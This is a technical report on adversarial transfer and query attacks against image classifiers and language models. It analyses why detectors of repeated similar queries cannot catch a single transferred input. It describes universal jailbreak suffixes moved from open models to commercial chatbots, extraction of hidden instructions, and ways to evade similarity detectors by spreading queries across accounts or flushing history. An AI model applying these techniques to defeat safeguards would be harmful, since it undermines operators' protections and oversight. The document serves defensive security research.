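# Transfer attacks that need no queries, and the limits of defenses that count queries

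## How adversarial inputs are made with and without querying the target

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. Research papers usually call it an "adversarial example", a term that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for pictures with barely visible alterations. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives a typical case. An image classifier, a network that assigns each picture a label from a fixed list, correctly recognizes a tiger cat in a photograph. Someone then shifts the pixel values slightly in a specific pattern, and the network labels the picture "bus". The pattern matters more than the size of the shift. Szegedy and colleagues found that crafted alterations to handwritten digits fooled two of their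 networks every time, while stronger random noise caused no errors in either.

Someone attacking a chatbot usually wants an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an automatic search to find a suffix, a string of text that an attacker adds to the end of a request. The suffix made language models more likely to comply with many different requests, which is why such a string is called a universal suffix. A human reader can see the whole suffix, so adversarial text can work without being hidden.

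An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen output, such as "bus". ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 labels and a targeted attack with only one. Success rates for the two goals are therefore not comparable, and when a study reports a single "attack success rate", the number often covers only one of them.

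### What the attacker can see

In its glossary of attacks on AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) separates white-box attackers, who know everything about a model, including its internal parameters, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it and can at most use the same interface as ordinary users. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, which is how much the model's error would rise or fall if each number in the input changed slightly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that a single gradient calculation is often enough to make an adversarial input. The attacker moves every pixel up or down by the same tiny amount ε, choosing whichever direction raises the error.

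One explanation of why such small changes can fool a model starts with a model that computes a weighted sum of n pixels. If each pixel changes by at most ε and the weights have average size m, the sum can shift by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large for a photograph even when ε is small.

The operator of a hosted model keeps the weights (the model's learned parameters) on its own servers, so an attacker cannot compute the gradient directly and can reach this target model only by sending inputs. Some services return a probability for every label, some return the top few, and some return only the label itself. The attacker can estimate the gradient from these responses, which is called a query attack, or compute a gradient on another model and hope that the resulting input also fools the target, which is called a transfer attack.

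### Building the input by asking the target

A query attack sends the target many variants of an input and uses the answers to improve it. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, describe a version for services that return probabilities. Suppose the attacker wants the cat labelled "bus". Starting from the photograph x, the attacker draws n random patterns u₁ to uₙ and makes two copies of the photograph for each, one with a faint trace of the pattern added and one with the same trace subtracted. All 2n copies go to the target, which returns a probability of "bus" for each. A pattern whose addition raised that probability points in a useful direction, and a pattern whose addition lowered it points the other way. The weighted average of all the patterns is the estimated gradient:

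$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(\text{bus}\mid x+\sigma u_i)-P(\text{bus}\mid x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

Here σ sets how faint the patterns are. The attacker moves the photograph a small step along ĝ, checks that it is still close to the original, and repeats the process from the new position.

The queries are nearly identical because σ must be small. A gradient describes the model's behavior at one point, and the difference in the brackets approximates it only near that point, where the model's response is close to a straight line. The copies in a batch are therefore almost the same picture, and because each step is also small, the next batch is close to the last one. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built the first detector of this kind on that observation in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*.

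If the target returns only a label, the attacker has no probabilities to compare but can follow the decision boundary, the border in the space of all pictures where the label changes. The attack of Brendel and colleagues starts with a picture that already has an acceptable label. For a targeted attack, this can be any photograph the target labels "bus". For an untargeted one, it can be random pixels that the target does not label "cat". Each round tries a small random sidestep that keeps the distance to the cat photograph unchanged. If the label stays acceptable, the attack tries a small move towards the cat. It keeps only the moves that preserve an acceptable label, so the picture moves along the boundary and gradually comes to look like the cat, while the target still labels it "bus" in the targeted case. The steps must be short enough that the boundary is roughly flat at that scale, which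 the attack checks by seeing whether about half of the sidesteps succeed. Every trial uses a query, so the target again receives a long run of pictures that barely differ.

The number of queries an attack needs depends on the method, the goal and what the service returns. The most literal way to estimate a gradient is to nudge one number of the input at a time. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) gives the count for this method as two queries per number. A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so one step would take 6,144 queries. Nudging the input in random patterns takes far fewer. Ilyas and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier with randomly chosen target labels and needed a median of 11,550 queries when they could see all the probabilities, 49,624 when they saw only the top label with its probability, and 2.7 million when they saw only the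 label. Between 90 and 99 percent of these attacks succeeded.

Later methods need fewer queries. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, cites untargeted attacks that often succeed in fewer than 100 queries when the target returns the probability of every class. Attacks that see only the label still need up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026). Even a hundred versions of one image would be unusual in a server's log.

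Every query attack therefore has a query budget, the number of queries the attacker can make before the operator steps in or the money runs out. Price alone is a weak limit, because Ilyas and colleagues found that one commercial image filter cost $2.40 per thousand queries, or about $2,400 for a million. Suya, Suri and colleagues note that rate limits and the attacker's wish to avoid suspicion also restrict the number of queries.

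### Building the input offline

A transfer attack does all of this work on the attacker's own computer. The attacker first chooses one or more surrogates, which are models that do the same job as the target and whose weights the attacker has, either because someone published them or because the attacker trained the models on similar data. The attacker has white-box access to the surrogates, so the gradients are exact and require only computing time. The attacker refines the input on the surrogates for as long as seems useful, then submits the result to the target once.

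Transfer attacks work because separately trained models make some of the same mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues measured this on handwritten digits by altering images to fool one small classifier and feeding them to others. For one pair of simple linear classifiers, 87.1 percent of the images made for one caused errors in the other. For other pairs, only 2 percent did. The rate also depended on the direction of transfer. Images made to fool the larger of two similar networks fooled the smaller one 20.3 percent of the time, while images made for the smaller fooled the larger 6.6 percent.

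Each of these figures is a transfer rate, written τ, which is the share of inputs built on surrogates that succeed on the target at the first submission. τ depends on the target, the set of surrogates, the way the input is built and the goal. The goal has a large effect. In the ImageNet experiments of Suya, Chi and colleagues, targeted inputs built on the best single surrogate transferred 0.2 percent of the time, while query attacks that estimated the gradient from the target's answers almost always succeeded.

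Lee and colleagues identify two drawbacks for the attacker: the surrogate's training data must closely resemble the target's, and training a surrogate for a complicated task takes substantial resources. Published models remove much of that burden, and good photograph classifiers are free to download. Suya and colleagues caution that this availability is particular to images and may not hold in other fields, especially security-critical ones. It does hold for language, where Zou and colleagues built their suffix on open models from the Vicuna family. The suffix also drew forbidden answers from the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, though with very uneven success. NIST lists models with published weights as a feasible route for attacks on closed ones. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) concludes more generally that an operator cannot protect a model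 effectively by keeping its parameters and query access private.

### What "zero-query" counts

A zero-query attack is a transfer attack that sends the target nothing while the attacker is building the input. The name is slightly misleading, since the finished input must still reach the target. It follows a convention stated in a survey by Suya and colleagues, who define query access as the ability to query the target before sending the final input. Their example of an attacker without query access is someone who writes malware to evade a victim's scanner but cannot test it on that scanner first. Other papers count the final submission. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* counts one query for each candidate that a transfer attack tries. The same attack can therefore appear as "zero queries" in one table and "one query" in another. This report does not count the final submission.

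Some transfer attacks do need queries. An attacker without a suitable surrogate can train one on the target's answers, which takes many queries. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a 2017 contest between attackers and defenders, calls such queries "probes" and reserves "complete black box" for the attacker who cannot send any. Probes leave traces that a defender may be able to detect. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, mention a detector for this kind of copying that can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to steal a single model. An attacker who downloads a surrogate does not need to send these queries.

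In a hybrid attack, the attacker submits a transferred input first and improves it with queries only if it fails.

### What a stateful defense compares

The simplest defense against query attacks is to cap the number of queries per user. NIST lists caps among the possible protections for language models but warns that they can interfere with legitimate uses. A cap applies regardless of what the queries contain. At 1,000 queries a day, the median attack of 11,550 queries would take twelve days instead of an afternoon, and labeling 11,550 unrelated pictures for a photo archive would also take twelve days.

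A stateful defense is meant to tell those two customers apart. It keeps a record of past queries, whereas most defenses evaluate each input separately. Hooda and colleagues describe the common design, which has four parts. A feature extractor turns each incoming query into a compact summary that should stay nearly the same when the picture changes only slightly. A store holds the summaries of past queries. A distance measure computes how far the new summary is from the stored ones. A threshold determines when the new query is too close to an old one, in which case the system flags it and the operator can reject the query or ban the account.

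Defenses that count similar queries differ mainly in how they summarize each picture. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to map similar-looking pictures to nearby points and measured the ordinary geometric distance between the points. A later system, Blacklight, cuts each picture into short stretches of rounded pixel values, computes a digital fingerprint of each stretch, and counts the fingerprints that two pictures do not share. Defenses also differ in which queries they compare. If a system compares queries only within one account, an attacker can spread the work among many accounts. A store shared by all accounts prevents this, but it holds more innocent queries that the system could wrongly match with one another.

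Legitimate queries can resemble each other, which limits how the defense can set its threshold. Chen and colleagues set theirs for a false positive rate (the share of legitimate queries wrongly flagged) of 0.1 percent on ordinary images arriving in random order, and they conceded that a real service might need a lower rate. At a million legitimate queries a day, 0.1 percent means a thousand false alarms. Real traffic may also be less varied than a shuffled collection of images. Lee and colleagues give the example of surveillance cameras, which produce nearly identical consecutive frames with no attacker involved. An operator can narrow the definition of "too close" to avoid flagging such customers, but then more attack queries pass as well. Hooda and colleagues show that this trade-off exists whatever feature extractor the operator picks.

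All four parts of the defense rely on resemblance between queries, but a zero-query attack submits only one, and the store may hold nothing similar. In that case, the defense can't distinguish the altered cat photograph from an ordinary user's query. Chen and colleagues wrote that their own method "by definition can not detect zero-query attacks" and proposed pairing it with a separate defense that makes the model harder to fool by transfer. Their method still restricts retries, because an attacker who fails and submits a second version of the same cat begins to leave a pattern. But it does not catch the first attempt, which succeeds with probability τ.

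## Theory: what a limit on queries can and cannot guarantee

A detector of repeated queries lets the first attempt through, and this alone sets an upper limit on what the defense can achieve. Let S(q) be the probability that the best possible attacker succeeds against an undefended target after q queries, not counting the final submission. S(q) never falls as q grows, because an attacker with more queries can ignore the extra answers. S(0) is the transfer rate τ of the best attack built entirely offline, and S(∞) is the best attacker's success rate with unlimited queries.

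### The ceiling of 1 − τ

Suppose the operator adds a stateful defense that acts only on the query history. An attacker with a finished input submits it once. The store holds nothing similar, the target answers as it would have without the defense, and the attack succeeds with probability τ. The best attacker does at least this well, so the success rate against the defended target, written S_D, satisfies

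$$S_D \ge \tau,\qquad 1-S_D \le 1-\tau,\qquad S(\infty)-S_D \le S(\infty)-\tau$$

Robustness, the share of attacks that fail, is 1 − S_D and therefore cannot exceed 1 − τ. The defense can remove at most S(∞) − τ, the part of the attacker's success that depends on queries. If τ is 20 percent and an attacker with unlimited queries would succeed 95 percent of the time, the best possible detector lowers the success rate by 75 percentage points, to 20 percent.

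Even a detector that catches every pair of similar queries may fall short of this ceiling, because an attacker can train a surrogate on the target's answers to ordinary pictures that need not resemble each other. A better surrogate raises τ.

A tester can use the formula without finding the best attack. If an attack using a free surrogate succeeds 30 percent of the time, the best attack succeeds at least as often, so robustness is at most 70 percent. A low measured success rate does not show that robustness is high, because someone else may have a better surrogate.

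The argument also applies to inputs other than images. *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025), a paper on network intrusion detection, lists two alarms that a transfer attack avoids: alerts for excessive querying and signatures of known query patterns.

### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the target answers a first submission exactly as it would without the defense. This assumption fails if the operator adds noise to every input, compresses every picture, or passes every request through a second model. These measures apply regardless of the query history, so they change the transfer rate. The ceiling becomes 1 − τ′, where τ′ is the transfer rate against the modified system. An attacker can add the same processing to the surrogate and rebuild the adversarial inputs, so the operator should measure τ′ with inputs rebuilt in this way.

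Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) make a formal case for this kind of defense in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* They construct a task on which an attacker can defeat every fixed model below a certain size, but a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input withstands every transfer attack within the stated limits on computing. The task is artificial and the proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions, but the result shows that extra computation on each input can stop transfer attacks, which counting queries cannot do.

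The derivation also assumes that the input resembles nothing in the store. An attacker who first submits the unaltered photograph to check its label breaks this assumption, because the altered copy will then match the stored original. A widely shared photograph may already be in the store, but a detector that flags the altered copy for that reason will also flag the next innocent user who submits the photograph. An operator could load known attack strings into the store in advance, but the defense would then work as a blocklist and miss new strings.

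Finally, the attacker must need only one success, such as a single forbidden answer or one malicious file that gets past a scanner. Banning the account afterwards does not undo that success. An attacker who needs r successes in a row from independent inputs succeeds with probability τ^r. If τ is 60 percent, the chance of five in a row is about 8 percent. A longer attack also gives the operator more queries to compare, which helps detection unless honest traffic is just as repetitive, as it is with surveillance cameras.

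### Many inputs, and one string used many times

Someone who sends N different inputs once each can expect about τN successes, even if the outcomes are correlated, because expected values add without independence. At a transfer rate of 3.4 percent, a thousand altered photographs yield about 34 successes, and a similarity detector has only unrelated pictures to compare. A low τ therefore protects any one picture much better than it protects a service whose attackers will accept any success. Against these attackers, a cap on volume is more effective than a similarity detector, because an account limited to a thousand submissions a day can expect at most about 34 successes a day.

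Every use of a universal suffix after the first repeats text already in the store, so a defense that compares parts of inputs can match the suffix even when the requests have nothing else in common. If the defense blocks the suffix after m uses, the attacker gets at most m successes from it and must then build another.

The counterpart for images is a single faint pattern that fools a classifier when added to many different photographs. It would be harder for a detector to match, because image detectors are designed to ignore faint changes. Blacklight, for example, rounds pixel values in steps of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255, as Hooda and colleagues describe, so it would still treat two different photographs with the same faint pattern as different.

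An attacker can also prepare several candidates for one goal. Each fails with probability 1 − τ, and if the failures are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − τ)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-\tau)^k$$

If an attacker's k candidates do not resemble one another, a history-based defense flags none of them, and robustness is at most (1 − τ)^k. When τ is 3.4 percent, at least one of twenty candidates succeeds about half the time, and when τ is 63.6 percent, at least one of two succeeds 87 percent of the time. Twenty versions of one cat photograph resemble one another, so the defense can limit the attacker to roughly the first.

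Real candidates rarely fail independently. Those built on the same surrogate share its weaknesses, and some goals are hard for every candidate. If each goal has its own success chance p, and these chances average τ, the attacker's overall rate with k candidates is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k. This function flattens as p rises, so its average is lower than 1 − (1 − τ)^k, the rate for independent failures. For example, if half the goals have a 60 percent chance and the other half have none, τ is 30 percent. Five candidates then succeed on 49 percent of goals, while the formula for independent failures gives 83 percent. At the extreme, if every candidate succeeds on the same 3.4 percent of goals and fails on the rest, twenty candidates achieve no more than one.

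An attacker can counter this by choosing candidates that fail in different cases. If each one succeeds where the others fail, the combined success rate can exceed the formula's value, up to kτ. Experiments are needed to measure how much the failures of real jailbreak suffixes overlap.

### A perfect detector on two datasets

The ceiling has very different consequences for different targets. In 2019, Suya and colleagues reported the transfer rate and the success rate with queries for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The figures come from targeted attacks built on several surrogates at once. The success rate with queries is a range because they tried two query methods, each starting from the transferred input.

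| Dataset | Transfer rate τ | Success with queries | Ceiling on robustness | Most a detector can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 98.2–99.8% | 36.4% | 34.6–36.2 points |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | 98.0–100% | 96.6% | 94.6–96.6 points |

On CIFAR-10, a perfect detector lowers attack success by about 35 percentage points, and nearly two in three attacks still work. On ImageNet, the same detector lowers it by up to about 97 points and stops almost all attacks. A laboratory that tested the detector only against query-based attacks that start from the original picture would record complete protection on both datasets.

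These figures are out of date, and 3.4 percent was not the best achievable rate even in 2019, because Suya and colleagues left out three techniques for raising transfer that other researchers had already published. The success rates with queries approximate S(∞) and may be slightly low, because the experiments limited the number of queries in each attack (to 4,000 per picture on CIFAR-10).

### How many queries an attacker needs

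The ceiling concerns S(0), and a separate body of theory concerns how fast S(q) rises from there. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies two-label classifiers that reveal only the predicted label. The adversarial risk is the share of inputs that some alteration of size at most ε can push to a wrong label. An attacker who knew the classifier completely would reach this share. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker reach at least half of it, with 99 percent probability over the random draw of the training set. After the last query, the attacker must commit to a rule that assigns an alteration to every possible input.

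This attacker has unlimited computing time and knows the distribution of the data, the correct labels and the learning algorithm. It lacks only the training set and any random choices made during training. If it had those, it could rerun the training, obtain the target and need no queries. Other definitions are stricter about what counts as success. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) counts queries as a function of the number of points under attack and requires the attacker to find an adversarial input wherever one exists.

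The main result is a lower bound. Imagine training the classifier over and over on fresh samples. Let P* be the share of the resulting classifiers on which the best alteration rule fixed in advance reaches half of the adversarial risk. An attacker who may fail with probability κ then needs at least

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{1-\kappa}{P^*}\right)$$

queries. The proof draws the attack as a tree. Each query has two possible answers, so q queries lead to at most 2^q endpoints, and each endpoint holds one alteration rule. No rule works on more than a share P* of the possible classifiers. All the endpoints together must cover a share of at least 1 − κ, so there must be at least (1 − κ)/P* of them, and the logarithm of that number gives the queries. Głuch and Urbanke phrase the argument in terms of entropy, a measure of unpredictability in yes-or-no questions. A learning algorithm has high-entropy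 decision boundaries if each new training run puts the classifier's mistakes somewhere else.

The logarithm makes large guarantees hard to obtain. The bound is about ten queries if the best fixed rule works on one classifier in a thousand, and about thirty if it works on one in a billion. A guarantee of a thousand queries would require P* to be around 2^−1000.

Some algorithms achieve such unpredictability on simple tasks. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives each point the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke analyzed it theoretically on points from two parallel line segments, one for each label. The mistakes near any spot depend only on the few training examples around it, so an attacker who explores one stretch learns nothing about the next. For a suitable success threshold, the number of queries an attack needs grows in proportion to the size of the training set. A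 classifier that separates the same segments with a straight line can be attacked with very few queries, because two short searches locate two points on the line, which are enough to determine it.

Quadratic networks, a simple type of neural network, are an intermediate case when they classify d-dimensional points from two concentric spheres. Their decision boundary is an ellipsoid with about d² parameters, so roughly d² queries should be enough to attack them. The lower bound on the number of queries needed is proportional to d, and its proof covers only a simplified version of the network's errors.

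Another of their theorems gives a lower bound on queries that depends on the classifier's accuracy. Let δ be the classifier's ordinary error rate and η its adversarial risk. Suppose that, for every point within the attacker's reach, at most a fraction Cδ of the classifiers that training could produce misclassify it. The attacker then needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. With C = 1, the bound is about 64 queries in the sphere experiments they cite, where the estimated error was about 10^−20 and the adversarial risk was one half. For a classifier with 7 percent error that an attacker could fool on every input, the bound is between two and three queries.

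Transfer undermines even that guarantee, because if one altered input fools a third of the classifiers that training could produce, then Cδ is at least one third and the formula gives zero or less. The theorem protects a model only if retraining changes which inputs fool it, and attacks transfer when the same inputs still fool the retrained model.

A good surrogate is a sign of low entropy. The attacker in the definition can train any number of surrogates without contacting the target, so P* already includes everything that surrogates can achieve. If a rule built on surrogates reaches half of the adversarial risk on nearly all retrained targets, P* is close to 1 and the bound becomes trivial. The CIFAR-10 rate of 63.6 percent would pass that halfway mark with no queries, but the ImageNet rate of 3.4 percent would fall far below it. This comparison is loose because those attacks were targeted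 and the theory has only two labels.

τ and P* are still different quantities. τ is a share of inputs on one target, while P* is a share of possible targets, and a single surrogate tried on a single target says little about P*. The reverse inference also fails. P* refers to the best possible rule, so a badly chosen surrogate can produce a low τ against a target whose mistakes are entirely predictable.

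Głuch and Urbanke also describe a defense that adds randomness to any accurate classifier and at most doubles its ordinary error. It guarantees that an attack needs a number of queries proportional to the gap between the classes divided by the product of √d and the size of the alteration, where d is the count of numbers in the input. For a picture of 3,072 numbers, √d is about 55, so, ignoring constant factors, the guarantee exceeds one query only if the alteration is less than 1/55 of the gap.

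Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, attacked seven language models to extract hidden instructions, draw out harmful answers, or recover text that a model had been trained to forget. They estimated how many bits of information about the attack's success each reply revealed. For attacks that adapt to the replies, the number of queries needed was roughly inversely proportional to the information revealed per reply. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities behind each word, and a few dozen when they saw the model's written reasoning. Hiding the probabilities and the reasoning therefore makes a query attack much longer, but it doesn't affect a transfer attack, because the attacker reads no reply before submitting.

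### Detection and false alarms

An operator who cannot make queries useless can try to recognize them. Hooda and colleagues derive a limit on how well this can work without flagging innocent customers. The detector has stored a picture x when the attacker sends x + δ, where δ is random noise with spread β. If α is the chance that the summaries of two natural pictures fall within the detector's threshold, their theorem amounts to

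$$\text{detection rate} \le \Pr\!\left(\lVert\delta\rVert \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

M is the average distance between natural pictures. K_U and K_L are the largest and smallest factors by which the feature extractor stretches distances when it turns pictures into summaries. The proof has two steps. First, to keep false alarms rare, the threshold cannot exceed K_U·M/(1 − α), since otherwise too many natural pairs would fall under it. Second, the detector misses any query whose noise is longer than the threshold divided by K_L, because even the smallest stretch then puts the summaries farther apart than the threshold.

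The bound is loose in the case that matters most. Natural pictures are far apart and attack noise is usually faint, so the probability on the right side of the bound is close to 1 even when α is zero. The theorem therefore allows nearly perfect detection with almost no false alarms. It becomes restrictive only when the noise is comparable in length to the distance between pictures.

The stronger evidence for a trade-off comes from their measurements on Blacklight and a second detector, PIHA. They drew a million images from each of two collections, and in every setting, catching more attack queries meant flagging more innocent ones. Wider noise made this trade-off worse, and both detectors performed poorly on ImageNet once β exceeded 0.01. Wider noise also hinders the attacker, because it gives a poorer estimate of the gradient, so each step raises the model's error less.

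None of this applies to a single submission. The detection rate is the chance that x + δ matches a stored x, and a zero-query attacker has never sent x. The detector can flag the input only by accident, at about the same per-submission rate, α, as it flags ordinary pictures. The attack therefore succeeds with probability τ(1 − α). At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the CIFAR-10 success rate falls from 63.6 to 63.5 percent. To stop one in ten of these attacks this way, an operator would also have to reject about one in ten legitimate submissions.

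### Why the value of τ has to come from measurement

All of these formulas take τ as given. The closest thing to a formula for τ itself comes from Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, who prove a lower and an upper bound on the transfer rate between two models. For targeted attacks, the lower bound has the form

$$C-k\sqrt{1-s}$$

where s is the lowest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients over all inputs. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the gradients point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. C and k depend on the models' error rates, the size of the alteration and the models' smoothness, which describes how slowly the gradients change from one input to the next. The upper bound uses the highest similarity and holds only for small alterations.

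An outsider cannot compute either bound without the target's gradients. The operator has the gradients but cannot search every possible picture for the extreme values, and checking the similarity on a sample of pictures cannot replace that search. Suya and colleagues found that the gradients of their surrogates and targets on CIFAR-10 were almost at right angles, yet 63.6 percent of the inputs transferred. Yang and colleagues explain that this can happen because gradients at right angles guarantee low transfer only if both models are also smooth.

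Other theorems establish whether transferable inputs exist, without giving a rate. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) assume that a smooth function generates the data from random numbers. Under that assumption, two accurate classifiers share adversarial alterations, and the guarantee weakens by only twice the share of inputs on which they disagree. But these alterations may be hard for an attacker to find, and real photographs may not fit the assumption.

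How often adversarial inputs transfer between two models can depend heavily on the training data. In a small experiment in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues (2017) trained two models to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and more than 60 percent of adversarial inputs transferred between them. They then changed two central pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. Both models trained on the new images were still easy to fool, but different alterations fooled each one. An operator therefore cannot infer τ from knowing that the target and the surrogate are both vulnerable.

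The most general results treat transfer as a contest between parties with limited computing power. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) define a transferable attack as one that fools every defender within a given computing limit, using inputs that no such defender can tell from natural ones. No detector within that limit would help against such an attack, even with a query history. They prove that these attacks exist for some tasks, and that a defense exists against every attacker for tasks of bounded VC dimension, a standard measure of how complex a set of classifiers is.

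The later paper by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss gives a simple example based on encryption. Each natural input contains its label twice, once in plain form and once encrypted, and the encrypted copy is the true one. The attacker sends inputs whose plain label is random. A defender who reads the plain label is wrong half the time and cannot notice the mismatch without breaking the encryption. The paper also proves that every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defense, provided the side with the guarantee has roughly the square of its opponents' computing resources. The guarantees are weak. With one choice of constants, either the attack fools defenders on at least 21 percent of inputs, or the defense may still be wrong on as many as 54 percent of the inputs it fails to recognize as an attack. The operator of a particular classifier cannot use the theorem to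 determine which case applies or what share of inputs built on a particular surrogate will succeed.

An operator therefore has to measure τ, but cannot test every surrogate. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that full coverage is computationally infeasible and propose testing a varied selection. They would compare networks by centered kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks respond internally to the same inputs. The operator would pick at least one surrogate that scores high against the target (above about 0.55 for common image networks) and at least one that scores low (below about 0.35), then estimate the overall risk by regression. Attacks built on similar surrogates should transfer best, while those built on dissimilar ones may expose weaknesses that the others miss. Cox and Bunzel do not test the method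 in the paper. Whatever surrogates the operator picks, the highest transfer rate found gives only an upper bound on robustness, which a better surrogate could lower.

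## Experiments on classifiers that watch for repeated similar queries

Researchers who build similarity detectors have tested them mainly against query attacks. For transfer attacks, they usually recommend a second defense or assume that the attacker has no surrogate. In 2019, Chen and colleagues went further than most and tested both a detector and a companion defense against transfer attacks. Their classifier labeled about 92 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly and returned only the label.

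### Counting accounts per successful attack

Their detector keeps a separate history for each account. A neural network, the similarity encoder, reduces each incoming picture from 3,072 numbers to 256. Chen and colleagues trained it on pairs of pictures. Some pairs consisted of a picture and a slightly changed copy, such as a rotated or brightened one, and others consisted of two different pictures. If the encoder turns a picture and its copy into eᵢ and eₚ, and two different pictures into eⱼ and eₙ, training minimizes

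$$\lVert e_i-e_p\rVert^2+\max\!\big(0,\;m^2-\lVert e_j-e_n\rVert^2\big)$$

The first term pulls a picture and its copy together, and the second pushes different pictures apart until the distance between them reaches m.

For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar pictures in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one. It raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. Using more neighbors allows a higher threshold at the same 0.1 percent false positive rate, which forces an attacker to spread queries farther apart. Chen and colleagues chose 50 because the gain levels off at that number. After an alarm, the operator cancels the account and the attacker must open a new one with an empty history. The number of detections per successful attack therefore equals the number of accounts the attacker uses up.

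The experiments used two standard query attacks, each with a random target label and allowed to change any color value by at most 5 percent of its full range. Both succeeded every time. The gradient-estimating attack of Ilyas and colleagues took 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections, while the boundary attack took 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both results work out to about one detection per 51 queries, the highest rate possible, because the detector can flag a query only after seeing 50 earlier ones. Even at that rate, an attacker with about 288 accounts could still obtain the adversarial input using the boundary attack.

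Chen and colleagues also designed attacks to evade their own detector. The most effective one triggered 97 detections per success, or one per 138 queries, and succeeded 76 percent of the time. When they replaced the encoder with plain pixel distance, the same attack triggered only 12 detections per success, so most of the protection came from the encoder. Another attack, which trained a surrogate on the target's answers, triggered 82 detections per success but succeeded only 14 percent of the time, even with an untargeted goal. These averages cover successful attempts only. If failed attempts use as many accounts, the surrogate-training attack needs nearly 600 accounts per success.

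The results apply only to services that return a label without probabilities. Chen and colleagues found that an attacker who also sees the probabilities can evade the detector.

### The cost of avoiding detection

They then estimated how much money or time an attacker would need to avoid detection altogether with one account, assuming the attacker knows when an alarm is about to occur. If the history holds the account's last 10,000 queries, the attacker sends 10,000 unrelated pictures before each of the 97 alarms to push the old queries out. At Google's price of $1.50 per thousand, these 970,000 queries cost about $1,500, compared with about $20 for the same attack on an undefended service. If the history instead keeps every query for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait 100 hours 97 times, which takes more than a year.

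An attacker would not normally know when an alarm is coming, so working from one account would cost more than $1,500. But using 97 accounts would cost less than $1,500 if each cost less than about $15 to open, so the protection depends heavily on how hard it is to create accounts.

None of these costs applies to a transfer attack, which the detector cannot catch by definition. Submitting one finished input costs 0.15 cents at the same price.

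### Ensemble adversarial training as the companion defense

To defend against transfer attacks, Chen and colleagues turned to a training method that Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues introduced in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Ordinary adversarial training adds adversarial inputs, usually computed from the model being trained, to the training data with their correct labels, so that the model learns to classify them. Tramèr and colleagues found that when each input comes from a single gradient calculation, the model can learn to have gradients near each picture that point in a direction unhelpful to an attacker. The attacks used in training then become weak, and the model appears to resist them without having become robust.

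One ImageNet network trained in this way misclassified 26.6 percent of inputs built on its own gradient but up to 40.8 percent of inputs transferred from other networks. An attacker with no access to the model could therefore do better than one who knew its weights but computed only one gradient.

Ensemble adversarial training generates some of its adversarial training inputs from other networks whose weights stay fixed. The model being trained cannot weaken those inputs by distorting its own gradient, so it has to learn to classify them. In the ImageNet experiments, half of each training batch consisted of adversarial inputs, generated from either the current model or the fixed networks, chosen at random. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the trained model with inputs generated from networks they had not used in training. For the larger of their two architectures, the highest error rate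 under any transfer attack was 44.4 percent with normal training, 34.5 percent with ordinary adversarial training and 27.0 percent with the ensemble method. Error on unaltered images rose only from 19.6 to 20.2 percent.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to CIFAR-10, using three fixed networks from the ResNet family, a common design for image classifiers. They built the test attacks on a fourth ResNet they had trained on the same images as the target.

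| Test | Normal training | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Error on unaltered pictures | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| Untargeted transfer, one gradient calculation | 73.8% | 14.4% |
| Untargeted transfer, longer optimization | 59.1% | 16.4% |
| Targeted transfer, longer optimization | 18.8% | 1.0% |

Transfer fell sharply in all three tests. The untargeted rates were close to the model's 14.6 percent error on unaltered pictures. If those rates include pictures the model would have misclassified anyway, the alterations caused few additional errors. For an attacker who will accept success on any picture, the submission fees for one targeted success rise from about 0.8 cents to 15 cents, still far below the $1,500 that Chen and colleagues calculated for a query attack.

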